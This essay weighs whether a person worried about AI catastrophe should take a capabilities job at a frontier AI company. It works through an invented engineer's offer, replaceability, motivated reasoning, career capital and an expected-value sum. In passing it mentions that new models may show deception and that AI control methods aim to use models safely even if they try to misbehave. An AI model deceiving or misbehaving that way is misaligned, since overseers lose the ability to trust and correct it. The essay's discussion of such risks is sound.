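# Joining a frontier AI company for influence or career capital, and the risk of motivated reasoning

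## What the choice is and the terms it turns on

Many people who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe take jobs at the companies building it. They say they will make the technology safer from inside, gain a say over what the company does, or acquire skills and contacts to use elsewhere. The jobs also pay very well, carry prestige, and involve interesting work. Someone who wants those things would find the safety reasons easy to believe, whether or not they are sound. So people disagree about both how these jobs affect the world and how well someone with a job offer can judge that.

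Hanna, an invented engineer, has such an offer. She is thirty-one and runs large computing clusters for a payments firm. She has read a good deal about AI and thinks there is about a one in ten chance that it causes a catastrophe in her lifetime, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines. She applied to the company for a job on a safety team. The company suggested a job on the team that keeps its training runs going instead, and the hiring manager mentioned that people sometimes move to safety after a year. A nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities has also offered her a job, at about a third of the pay. Nearly half of the company's package is shares, which become hers in stages over four years. Hanna wants the company job and thinks taking it would be good for the world.

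### The job and its effects

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are always included, but which other companies count changes over time. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, answers its own question with "it's complicated". Its August 2024 revision counted Meta as a fourth leader and Mistral and xAI as contenders. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine companies on safety, from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Hanna's offer could come from any of these companies, and she should ask each the same questions.

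Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful or the company more successful. 80,000 Hours puts the vast majority of jobs at these companies in this category, including marketing, fundraising, HR and operations. The commercial side is also growing. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed open roles at leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and found a fast increase in go-to-market jobs, which involve selling the product. Hanna's job on the training runs is a fairly pure case of capabilities work.

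Safety work is work aimed at lowering the chance that AI causes serious harm, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they work internally, or protecting model files from theft. Because this definition goes by aim and the other goes by effect, a single project can fall under both. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as a safety technique because it helps people control what a model does. But it also made models more useful, and 80,000 Hours grants that it arguably sped up the whole field. Acceleration means bringing powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for it. Critics see it as one of the two main harms of these jobs, along with directly helping to build the dangerous system.

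Hanna also hopes for influence, meaning an employee's ability to change what the company does, beyond doing the assigned work. Some employees seem to have a lot of it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers whose scarcity lets them clash publicly with company strategy. Researchers and other staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting AI regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson attributed its policy positions to what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology. Both accounts may be partly right, and an outsider can't easily tell how much the staff contributed. But Hanna would be one infrastructure engineer among many, and 80,000 Hours thinks most people should treat the chance to change a company's culture or decisions as a bonus, and seldom as a main reason to join.

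Career capital is whatever lets a person do more later: skills, knowledge, contacts, reputation, savings and character. Character is included because jobs shape the people who do them. Two years on the training team would teach Hanna things that few people outside can learn. But most of her colleagues would believe in the company, and she might leave less worried about the risk than she is now, without any reason she would accept today. This kind of change in beliefs or aims is called value drift.

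The counterfactual effect of taking the job is the difference between what happens if Hanna takes it and what would happen if she didn't. If she declines, the company will presumably hire someone else. Her replaceability is the degree to which that person would do the same work. Suppose the runner-up would keep the training runs going nine-tenths as well as she would. Then Hanna adds only a tenth of an engineer's worth of acceleration, and she may feel entitled to call the harm small.

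But the discount applies to everything else Hanna would do in the job. If the runner-up would also have raised the same worries in meetings nine-tenths as well, most of the good disappears along with most of the harm. People who refuse such jobs can make the opposite mistake, counting a whole engineer as withheld from the company while treating one more safety researcher as negligible. 80,000 Hours doubts that the discount is as large as people hope. An offer is some evidence that Hanna would do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of good people.

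### Motivated reasoning, error and deceit

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Often it involves only uneven standards, with no false beliefs. Hanna, who wants to join, reads an essay against joining and spends an hour finding the weak step. The next morning she reads a former colleague's cheerful account of life at the company and doesn't look for one. Everything she now believes may be true, but she has checked only the essay.

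She isn't lying. She would be knowingly deceiving her friends if she told them she was joining for safety while privately thinking the safety case was nonsense. Her case also differs from that of someone who openly takes the job for the pay. That person may be acting well or badly, but has made no claim about AI risk that the pay could distort.

Ordinary error is harder to tell apart from motivated reasoning, because one mistaken belief looks much the same whatever caused it. The difference shows up over many judgements. Suppose Hanna's case for the job depends on multiplying five estimates, and she is off by 20% on each. If these are ordinary errors, some estimates will be too high and some too low. With three high and two low, the product is about 11% too big. If she overestimates all five because she wants the job, a friend might find each estimate reasonable, but the product is about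 two and a half times what it should be.

The pull often comes from a conflict of interest, a stake that gives a person a reason to favour one conclusion. Company shares are the obvious example. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its first public share sale in November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company over safety that September, made a point of having left before any equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's position, and a person who has one can still reason well. The stake need not be financial, and it can also favour refusing the job, as it does for an engineer whose friends despise the AI companies, who has argued against them in public, or who is afraid of failing at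 the work.

The central difficulty is that a good argument and a rationalisation can contain the same sentences. Suppose Hanna writes to a friend: "They'll train the next model whether or not I'm there. Better that someone who worries about it is in the building, and in two years I'll understand these systems well enough to be useful anywhere." Someone who had weighed the matter fairly could write that, but so could someone who wanted the shares and stopped thinking once she reached a comfortable conclusion. The money Hanna stands to gain doesn't make her argument wrong, but she can't use the argument to prove she reasoned fairly, because she would have found it either way. Someone who refuses to join and says "I won't lend my hands to this" has the same problem, since the refusal could come from conviction or from a wish to keep the approval of people who already hold that view.

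Companies make their own version of this argument. Fortune (2026), reporting on Coxon's resignation, described the rationale for a company wanting to build extremely powerful AI first: it believes no rival will act as responsibly, so it has the best chance of building it safely. At most one company can be right, and each has a commercial reason to believe it is that company.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

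The companies say openly what they are trying to build. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, and many people doubt such dates, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If the forecasters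 are even roughly right, powerful AI will arrive before Hanna's shares have all vested, and perhaps before she has had much chance to use what the job taught her. Some people inside the companies also fear catastrophe. Fortune reported that after Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that he and others there believe AI could kill everyone.

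Few of the people at these companies work on that danger, though estimates vary. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a live report from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The teams he listed included alignment research, guardrails and investigations. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. That count had no firm definition of safety behind it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers only technical safety research and gives much lower estimates of 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, out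 of about 600 in the whole field.

The companies could settle this but mostly haven't. When the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff were on their safety research teams, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no figure. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, "10+". The choice of count matters for Hanna because one more person would add about 7% to a team of 15 but only half a percent to a staff of 200. If she hopes to move to the safety side, she will be tempted to remember the higher percentage.

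### What each kind of evidence can settle

Hanna can write her choice out as a calculation, the harm she might prevent minus the harm she might add, with each part adjusted for how likely it is and how replaceable she is. She can then see which beliefs are cruxes, meaning they would change her decision if they turned out to be false. The calculation can't establish whether those beliefs are true, and it will look more objective than it is if she picked the inputs with an answer in mind. She also needs to know whether a person may do harmful work at all for the sake of good results elsewhere, which is a moral question that no forecast or headcount can answer.

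Psychologists have tested how a stake in a conclusion changes people's judgement. Because the experimenters decide who gets the stake, they can say with some confidence that it caused the difference. But they measure averages across groups, so Hanna can't use their results to find out whether her own judgement is biased, and a small payment in a laboratory is very different from a four-year share grant. Researchers have also compared what people predict they would do when asked to take part in something wrong with what people actually do. These comparisons provide a base rate for judging any promise to object or to quit, but they can't show whether a particular person will keep it.

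The companies' own histories are more directly relevant. They include both successful and unsuccessful requests for change by safety-minded staff, but they rarely contain proof of who caused what, as the rival accounts of OpenAI's shift on regulation illustrate. Career data have a similar weakness. They can show where former employees went next, but the companies hire unusually able people, so later success may owe more to the person than to the job.

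First-person accounts are the best source on how the choice looked to the person making it, but a poor source on that person's motives, because people usually don't notice when their reasoning is motivated. Those who stay often hold shares, those who left in public protest have a position to defend, and those who left quietly or never applied have mostly written nothing.

That leaves the tests Hanna can run on herself. For example, before she starts, she can write down a leaving condition, which is an event that would make her resign. These tests may help her notice if she is using two standards. Passing them wouldn't make the job a good one, because an unbiased person can still be wrong about AI.

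## The arguments for joining, with the replies to each

Hanna could reason fairly and still end up with a bad argument for joining. She has about six to choose from, and people as worried about AI as she is disagree about all of them.

80,000 Hours covers most of the arguments for joining in its career review, which it published in June 2023 and substantially updated in August 2024. Events between the two versions made it more concerned about people working at these companies. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. But 80,000 Hours still thought that some people should take these jobs.

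80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid work if a primary effect is to speed up transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thinks the rule is pretty reasonable while nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but allows exceptions where the work lowers risk by more than it adds. It advises against jobs that mainly boost the company unless people trust the company's leaders and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

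Hanna's job on the training runs does badly by this standard. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that training larger models on more data and computing power probably sped up AI development the most, and that refining models afterwards mattered less. Companies now put much more effort into refinement, so the view that it matters less may be out of date, but Hanna would be keeping the large training runs going either way. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety jobs, as Hanna's did, and it tells applicants to watch for this.

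Its later advice is more urgent but not much different. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, rewrote the organisation's careers book, *80,000 Hours*, for 2026. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from the day the book came out in May, his short answer on frontier companies was still that it's complicated. Two months later, in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the job board's manager wrote that transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years and called for as many people as possible to help.

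Other people advise all engineers against joining frontier AI companies in any role. They think these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that no company has a workable plan for controlling it. They object to safety jobs too, because they think most safety work at a company makes the next model easier to sell or gives the company an excuse to keep going.

### Access to the newest models

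Some safety research is much easier to do inside a frontier AI company. Its researchers can study models before public release, with far more computing power than most outsiders have. Chughtai (2025), in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, written shortly before he joined a company's safety team, adds that findings made inside lead more directly to safer models. An outside researcher has to hope that someone at the company reads the paper, believes it and acts on it, while inside the company a manager has the job of making the case. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that new kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, can appear in a new generation of models. A researcher who has only older models may find them too late.

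How much this helps depends on the project. Todd's counterexample was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped pioneer AI control (methods for using an AI model safely even if it is trying to misbehave). Labenz thought people studying the inner workings of models could still make a lot of progress on openly available ones. Even people with experience of the companies disagree about how much the infrastructure helps. One researcher who replied to Chughtai wrote that it allows bigger experiments but makes small ones more annoying, and that avoiding it is often the most productive choice. Another reader answered that the companies have so much computing power per researcher that people can run more small experiments as well.

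Chughtai also raises two problems that get less attention elsewhere. Many more people want to join the safety teams than the companies can hire, so the work may not be very neglected, and the next-best candidate may be nearly as good. Also, most people on these teams who aren't senior speed up research that someone else has already chosen. Chughtai thinks most of the promising lines of safety research began elsewhere and moved into the companies once they had shown promise. If Hanna had an unusual idea of her own, a safety team might be a poor place to try it. The researcher who disliked the infrastructure reported having "a shocking amount of research freedom", but thought this was unrepresentative.

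A more basic objection is that safety research at a company also helps the company. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building those abilities. Ellen also doesn't expect general safety methods to catch up with the models, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.

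Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that safety work does sometimes speed up AI, but that a world moving almost as fast with no safety research would be scarier. He acknowledged that this answer fails if alignment and control are impossible. If they are possible, it seems like a good defence of research on the worst risks, but a weak one of work that mostly makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. It isn't a defence of Hanna's job, because she would be close to the newest models every day but have no time set aside to study them.

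### Steering the company

A company's plans depend partly on what its staff believe. If everyone who worries about catastrophe refuses to join, the people who do join will mostly talk to others who aren't worried. One reader who disagreed with Ellen even recommended capabilities jobs for this reason. Managers can easily dismiss a safety specialist who talks about extinction, since worrying is the specialist's job, but they may listen to an engineer who says the same thing.

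Labenz described a version of the argument, known as "ten people on the inside", in which a small group is enough if its members care about the right things and can act at critical moments. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that the first few such people might improve safety a lot, because they could take the easiest opportunities. By the same reasoning, Hanna would add less at a company that already has ten such people.

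80,000 Hours, which regards influence as a bonus, warns that someone who argues badly can make caution look unconvincing. It suggests spending almost all of one's working time doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. Someone on a safety team can easily follow this advice, but Hanna would have to gain influence by being very good at keeping large training runs going, which would speed up AI development.

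People who would always refuse such a job think the plan to influence the company from inside has too many steps. Each step is possible, but Hanna would have to complete all four: reach a position of influence, keep her own views while she got there, push the company to act against its commercial interests, and withstand the backlash for long enough to make a difference.

Chughtai is less pessimistic, and thinks one person may be able to shift a team's views but will find it much harder to shift a whole organisation's. Chughtai cites Altman's return to OpenAI as an example of the real power staff can have when they act together. But those staff were bringing back a chief executive whom the board had fired, so the example shows that staff can get what most of them want, which may have little to do with safety. Safety-minded employees have a mixed record of bringing about change.

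Hanna might also not stay long enough. Todd thought that most people can't keep working at a company whose mission they reject and tend to quit within a couple of years. He still thought it worth considering for the rare person who could stand it, partly because he found it pretty scary to imagine top companies with nobody worried about safety.

### A careful company at the front

A company that is more careful than its rivals could set an example for them, use its models for safety research, warn governments about dangers it finds in its own systems, and lobby for sensible laws. For example, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy in 2023, which set out what safeguards it needed before building or releasing more capable models. According to 80,000 Hours, this seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar policies within about a year.

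A company can do most of these things better if it is at or near the frontier. So if the company is careful enough, even working in sales or keeping its training runs going would do good by helping it succeed. The case for Hanna's job depends on this argument more than on any other.

Going faster might sometimes be safer. If developers hold back now while the supply of chips keeps growing, they might later make a sudden jump that gives everyone less time to adapt, a problem known as a hardware overhang. A careful company that moves quickly might also discourage more reckless ones from entering the field.

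Ellen doubts both claims. The supply of chips grows largely because AI companies buy so many, so it wouldn't keep growing at the same rate if they held back. As for discouraging rivals, Ellen asked whether OpenAI's fast release of ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects, which it clearly hadn't. 80,000 Hours gives the overhang argument some weight in general, but thinks Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures undermines OpenAI's use of it. Those ventures would help create the glut of chips that OpenAI says it is hurrying to avoid.

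Chughtai warns readers to be careful with this argument, since the staff of every company can make it about their own employer. 80,000 Hours adds that commercial pressure makes the companies behave more alike, and that employees are a biased source because companies hire people who already believe in them. It recommends giving more weight to costly actions, such as large expenditures, than to statements. Todd similarly told The Cognitive Revolution that people often judge a company by its good vibes, when they should look at particular decisions and ask whether its leaders kept a commitment once it became inconvenient.

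Hanna could do this, but it would take her much longer than reading the company's safety page. If evidence of the same quality wouldn't persuade her when it came from an engineer who had chosen a rival company, her own evidence shouldn't persuade her either.

### Raising the alarm

As companies become more secretive and use more of their models internally before release, employees may be the only people who can see a danger in time. A single employee brave enough to warn the public could do a great deal of good. The reader who recommended capabilities jobs saw this as another reason to take them, because safety staff may not know about everything the company is developing.

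People who would always refuse sympathize with this argument but see problems with it. Access depends on seniority, since a company that fears leaks will share its most sensitive information only with its most trusted people. Some of those people already say in private that they would speak up, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do.

A whistleblower also gets only one chance to report a problem. Even if the law prevents the company from firing her, the company can move her away from sensitive work. So she has a reason to wait for a more serious problem, and she may wait until it is too late.

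The evidence is also rarely clear. There may never be a moment when the danger becomes obvious, and what alarms an engineer may mean nothing to a journalist or a minister. In the discussion under Ellen's post, one reader argued that there was nothing yet to blow the whistle on, because everyone knew the companies were trying to build AGI and current models couldn't disempower anyone. Ellen replied that employees shouldn't wait until models could, and could already reveal things like illegally collected training data. Since two people who both fear catastrophe disagree this much about what justifies raising an alarm, Hanna can't assume she will recognise when she has good reason to raise one.

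Her one advantage is that someone who keeps the training runs going, even in quite a junior role, would probably know if the company secretly started a very large one. Watching for that is fairly specific, and a much better reason to join than a general hope of being present when decisions are made. She would still need to find out how much her contract restricts what she can say, which Chughtai thinks varies a lot between companies.

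### Career capital

80,000 Hours thinks that, for many people, frontier AI companies offer some of the best career capital available for working on AI safety. It thinks this can matter more than the job's direct impact for people early in their careers, because junior work has little effect and they have more time left to use what they learn.

Some people go further and argue that doing slightly harmful work for a while is fine if it leads to much better work later. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who tried to estimate the harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on capabilities would add about 1/6,000 to the field. The adviser thought the later benefit to safety was likely to be much larger than that harm.

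The comparison is weaker than it looks. Most authors at a conference don't work on the largest training runs, so Hanna's share of the work that matters most would be well above 1/6,000. Even a small share of a very large harm can be a large harm. The adviser also assumed that developing AI sooner doesn't reduce safety much, which most people who object to these jobs deny.

80,000 Hours is wary of this kind of argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, and it generally recommends trying hard to build the same skills elsewhere. But it thinks the argument has some merit, and that ruling out every plan that involves some harm would be too dogmatic.

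People also disagree about whether the companies are good places to learn. Those who would always refuse say that hiring is now so competitive that anyone who gets a machine learning research job is already good enough to do useful research elsewhere, and that the companies are chaotic and offer little direct mentoring. Chughtai thinks that talented colleagues and mentors at the companies speed up a researcher's development. Hanna is probably skilled enough to be useful to the nonprofit now, as its offer suggests. But she might not learn the same things there, since a nonprofit that tests models doesn't usually train large ones.

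Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for that year in roughly four or five years, since each later year yields about a fifth of a year's extra work. Training can therefore be worthwhile even on a short horizon. But this assumes that the only thing lost is the year itself. If Hanna's time at the company also brings powerful AI closer, she has to make up for that as well, and she has less time to do it.

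On an 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd said that career capital is worth more the longer we have before transformative AI. A new graduate who spent ten years working up to an influential government post might become ten or even a hundred times more able to help, so young people have some reason to bet on slower progress. Established people have less to gain and can concentrate on what would help if AI arrives soon. Hanna is closer to the established group than she might like to think when she is looking for reasons to take the job.

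Some former employees have used what they gained. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page partly for people at frontier companies, mentions Jade Leung, who went from leading governance at OpenAI to being chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. Both had worked on governance or policy, which was much closer to their later work than Hanna's job would be to safety research. The page is meant to encourage people, so it leaves out anyone who planned to move on and never did.

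### "Better me than someone else"

If Hanna declines the job, whoever takes it will probably care less about safety. One reader of Chughtai's post added that funding for independent safety work was scarce, so if Hanna applied for a grant instead, she would get money that would otherwise have gone to another safety researcher. The company would then have a less careful employee, and the safety field would be no bigger.

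That was a reasonable worry in early 2025, but by May 2026 Todd and Labenz had concluded on The Cognitive Revolution that there was plenty of funding for ambitious projects. Hanna also doesn't need a grant, because a nonprofit has offered her a job.

The wider argument works only if Hanna is no better than the runner-up at the harmful part of the job, is noticeably better at the helpful part, and has nothing more useful to do elsewhere. The first assumption is an odd one to rely on, because she would be hoping that she isn't especially good at her job. The second might hold on a safety team, where she could do more careful research than the next candidate. On the training team, it depends on her having influence and raising the alarm, which were already doubtful. People who would always refuse think the third assumption is the most obviously wrong, because policy work badly needs people with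 technical skills.

80,000 Hours is also skeptical of the argument. It doubts that people are so easy to replace, and it sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself, even if someone else would do it anyway. Hanna's replaceability can at least be estimated, but the estimate wouldn't settle whether replaceability should matter.

### Whether anyone should recommend these jobs

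80,000 Hours lists such jobs on its job board, so its misjudgements may affect hundreds of jobs, while an individual's bad choice affects only one. Ellen had written privately to its staff to object to particular listings. They removed one, a software engineering job that looked more focused on capabilities than it had at first, but by early 2024 they were still listing roles such as prompt engineer, IT support and product research engineer. Ellen complained that readers could click through to a company's application page without seeing any of the warnings in the career review.

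Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original review, replied for 80,000 Hours. Hilton thought working at these companies could be the best career step for some readers, even in non-safety roles, and said this was the main reason for listing the jobs. After a wave of resignations from OpenAI later that year, the job board's staff limited their OpenAI listings to security and direct safety roles. They also linked to the career review from their listings for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

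The current guidance for 80,000 Hours' job board says it endorses roles, not organisations. 80,000 Hours would hardly ever recommend a job that directly does serious harm, even as a means to some greater good. But it will list a role at a harmful organisation if the role itself causes little harm and offers a chance to do good, improve the organisation or gain skills. It advises people to take such a role only if it seems significantly better than their other options, because the job might change their values or signal support for the organisation's harmful work.

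This policy is sensible in principle, but it depends on telling harmful roles from harmless ones. When the board's staff already know an organisation and a type of role, they normally look at the details for less than a minute. That is probably long enough to recognise a security job, but it isn't long enough to find out whether an "alignment" team spends most of its time on the product. A reader who trusts the board may not realise that they need to check this themselves.

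Ellen would still object even if every listing were accurate. He thinks that treating each job as a private decision misses what a whole community could achieve by refusing together. If the organisations that advise people on doing good stopped recommending these companies and said why, many people would learn that something was wrong. Ellen would rather see less talented people with worse reputations take the jobs. Chughtai, by contrast, would much rather have the companies staffed by people who care about AI going well than by people who want status.

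Campaigners for a pause in AI development worry that people become reluctant to criticise a company once they have friends there, and that the employees themselves may stop supporting the campaign in public. Chughtai, who took one of these jobs, agrees that an employee who thinks the campaign group PauseAI is doing good work may struggle to say so. The campaigners also expect the companies to change the people who join much more than those people change the companies. Defenders of the jobs reply that friends influence each other, and that people outside the company can help an employee notice when her views are drifting.

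The advisers also have a conflict of interest. 80,000 Hours discloses in its review that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. As with Hanna's shares, this doesn't make the advice wrong. Ellen, who has publicly argued against the companies, has a stake in the opposite conclusion.

### Facts, forecasts and ethics

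Some of these disagreements are about facts that someone could settle by asking around, such as how much freedom safety researchers have and how often managers move them to other work. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours getting Gemini ready for launch, but said he couldn't confirm it. A survey of current and former staff would be much better evidence, as would data on how many people read the career review before applying through the job board. It is a little strange that people have argued about these jobs for so long without collecting more of this evidence.

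Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the dispute comes from different estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. People who think a catastrophe is very likely and alignment research is almost hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only way out, so they consider a job at an AI company useless or harmful. People who think AI is coming regardless and that we will probably avoid a catastrophe are much keener on working inside a company to improve the odds.

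But the probability of catastrophe can only be part of the explanation. Someone who puts it at 80% and thinks good safety research could halve it has an excellent reason to do that research, perhaps at a company. How much the work could change the probability matters more, as does whether a pause could realistically happen instead. Todd is unsure about both, and wants some people to build support for a pause while others prepare in case there isn't one.

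The ethical disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts and forecasts. Some people think it is never acceptable to help speed up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. 80,000 Hours thinks it sometimes is, if the work removes more risk than it adds. People also disagree about whether it matters that someone else would do the harm anyway, and about how sure an adviser should be before advising a stranger to take a job that might be harmful.

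Hanna's one-in-ten estimate puts her closer to the people who favour joining than to those who would always refuse. If she had been offered the safety job she applied for, she would have to settle most of these disagreements to decide, but for the training job she needs to settle only a few. That job would mainly speed up AI, so even by 80,000 Hours' more permissive standard she should turn it down, unless she has good reason to trust this company or can show that what she would do afterwards is worth the harm.

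## How the sum works, and which assumptions change its sign

Hanna's best remaining argument for the training job is that her later work will make up for the harm. She plans to spend three years keeping the training runs going, learn how the largest models get built, and then move to safety work that she couldn't do well today. She can test this plan by calculating its expected value, which means estimating each part in the same unit, multiplying the uncertain parts by their probabilities, and adding everything up.

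All of her numbers are invented. One unit is the good she would do in a year at the nonprofit that tests AI models.

### Building the sum

Value of taking the job = (yearly effect × years × share that would not have happened anyway) + (later gain × chance of moving to the better work × chance there is still time) − value of the best alternative in those years

Hanna starts with the job itself. She guesses that a year of work on the training runs does two units of harm by bringing powerful AI closer. She would stay for three years, but someone else would do most of the work if she declined, so she counts only 0.3 of the harm. That gives −2 × 3 × 0.3 = −1.8.

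Then she adds the career capital. She thinks the job could make her three times as useful as she would be at the nonprofit, and that this would last for ten years. That is two extra units a year, or 20 in total. She gives herself a 0.5 chance of moving to safety work and a 0.7 chance that the work will still matter by then, so the expected gain is 20 × 0.5 × 0.7 = +7.

Finally, she subtracts 3 for the three years she would have spent at the nonprofit. The total is −1.8 + 7 − 3 = +2.2, so she should take the job.

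All of the benefit comes after she leaves the training team. On her last day there she would be 4.8 units behind, and she would catch up only if the later work happened.

### Changing one number at a time

Changing her assumptions can make the total negative even if the job stays the same. If 0.8 of the harm wouldn't have happened without her, instead of 0.3, the total falls to −0.8. If she goes back to 0.3 but lowers the chance of moving to 0.2 and the chance that there is still time to 0.4, the career capital is worth only 1.6 and the total is −3.2.

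It is also useful to work out how far each number can change, with the others fixed, before the total reaches zero.

| Input | Hanna's guess | Value at which the total is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly effect of the job | −2 | −4.4 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Later gain from career capital | 20 | 13.7 |
| Chance of moving to the better work | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Chance there is still time | 0.7 | 0.48 |
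| Value of the alternative | 3 | 5.2 |

The break-even chance of moving on is about 34%, so Hanna should take the job if her real chance is 50% and refuse it if it is 30%. She has no good way to tell which of these is right.

The sum also counts a failed move as zero, which assumes that if Hanna doesn't get into the better safety work, she will leave after three years for something as good as the nonprofit. She might instead stay on the training team. If she stayed for another three years, she would do another 1.8 units of harm and give up another 3 units of good. At a 0.5 chance, this takes 2.4 off the total, leaving −0.2. Even if she does move, staying a fourth year to collect the last of her shares would cut the original +2.2 to +0.6, unless she was still learning a lot.

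She would also learn at the nonprofit. If three years there doubled her usefulness, the company job's advantage over the next ten years would be 10 units instead of 20, and the total would be −1.3.

People who know the field well disagree about the yearly effect of such a job, sometimes even about whether it is harmful. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether people worried about AI should take roles that advance its capabilities, and 11 replied. One thought the skills someone gained early in their career would probably do more good than their junior work did harm. Another thought the harm from hastening AI completely outweighed benefits like these. A third saw considerations of similar size on both sides. One possible benefit of powerful AI coming sooner was that fewer companies might be able to build it at the most dangerous time.

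Hanna's role is close to what a fourth adviser warned against most strongly. This adviser thought a lot of capabilities work was fairly harmless, but that people should avoid work on the bottlenecks to AGI, such as making large training runs more efficient, even if they would learn a lot from it. The adviser made exceptions for work that clearly benefits alignment or is done with careful measures to limit the harm. Keeping the runs going isn't quite the same as making them more efficient, but someone good at one will probably end up doing the other.

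Some of the inputs are also correlated. If Hanna is so good that a safety team will surely want her, she is probably also hard to replace on the training team. If her chance of moving rises to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the total is +5.0, but if the share of harm that depends on her also rises, to 0.8, the total is only +2.0.

### Whether someone else would do the work

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), by the philosopher and 80,000 Hours co-founder William MacAskill, is the best-known account of replaceability. MacAskill imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, someone slightly less efficient would take it and save nine, so Sophie's own contribution is one life a week.

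MacAskill then applies this to harmful work. Suppose Sophie takes a well-paid engineering job at a petrochemical company so she can give most of her pay to charity. Someone else would have taken the job and produced about as much carbon dioxide, so nobody is worse off because of her, and her donations make other people better off. She might also find ways to pollute less than her replacement would have.

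But Sophie, who was better than the runner-up at the charity, is assumed to be no more productive than the runner-up at the petrochemical company. If she were a better engineer too, the company would presumably produce more oil. MacAskill avoids this by assuming that she cares about emissions, and also cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else would have. Hanna can't do the same, because her plan depends on doing the job well enough that a safety team will want her.

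The size of the discount varies even within the paper. The lives-saved example implies that 90% of the good would have happened anyway, but MacAskill later uses 50% when estimating how much more a philanthropist can do. Hanna's total would be +3.4 with the first figure and +1.0 with the second. MacAskill grants in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in the example.

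80,000 Hours used to rely on the replaceability argument and later apologised for how it had done so. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd admitted that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He pointed out that even if half the harm would have happened anyway, half of a large harm is still a large harm. In the earlier *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn accepted that people should compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, but thought the replaceability argument was "highly suspect". Todd commented there that people did misuse the argument, but that 80,000 Hours never had.

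The runner-up may be noticeably worse than Hanna, since the company chose her, or there may be no acceptable runner-up, in which case the job stays empty. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the job stays empty, and that otherwise the runner-up would do seven-eighths as much as Hanna. Then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3 of the work depends on her, which is the figure in her sum.

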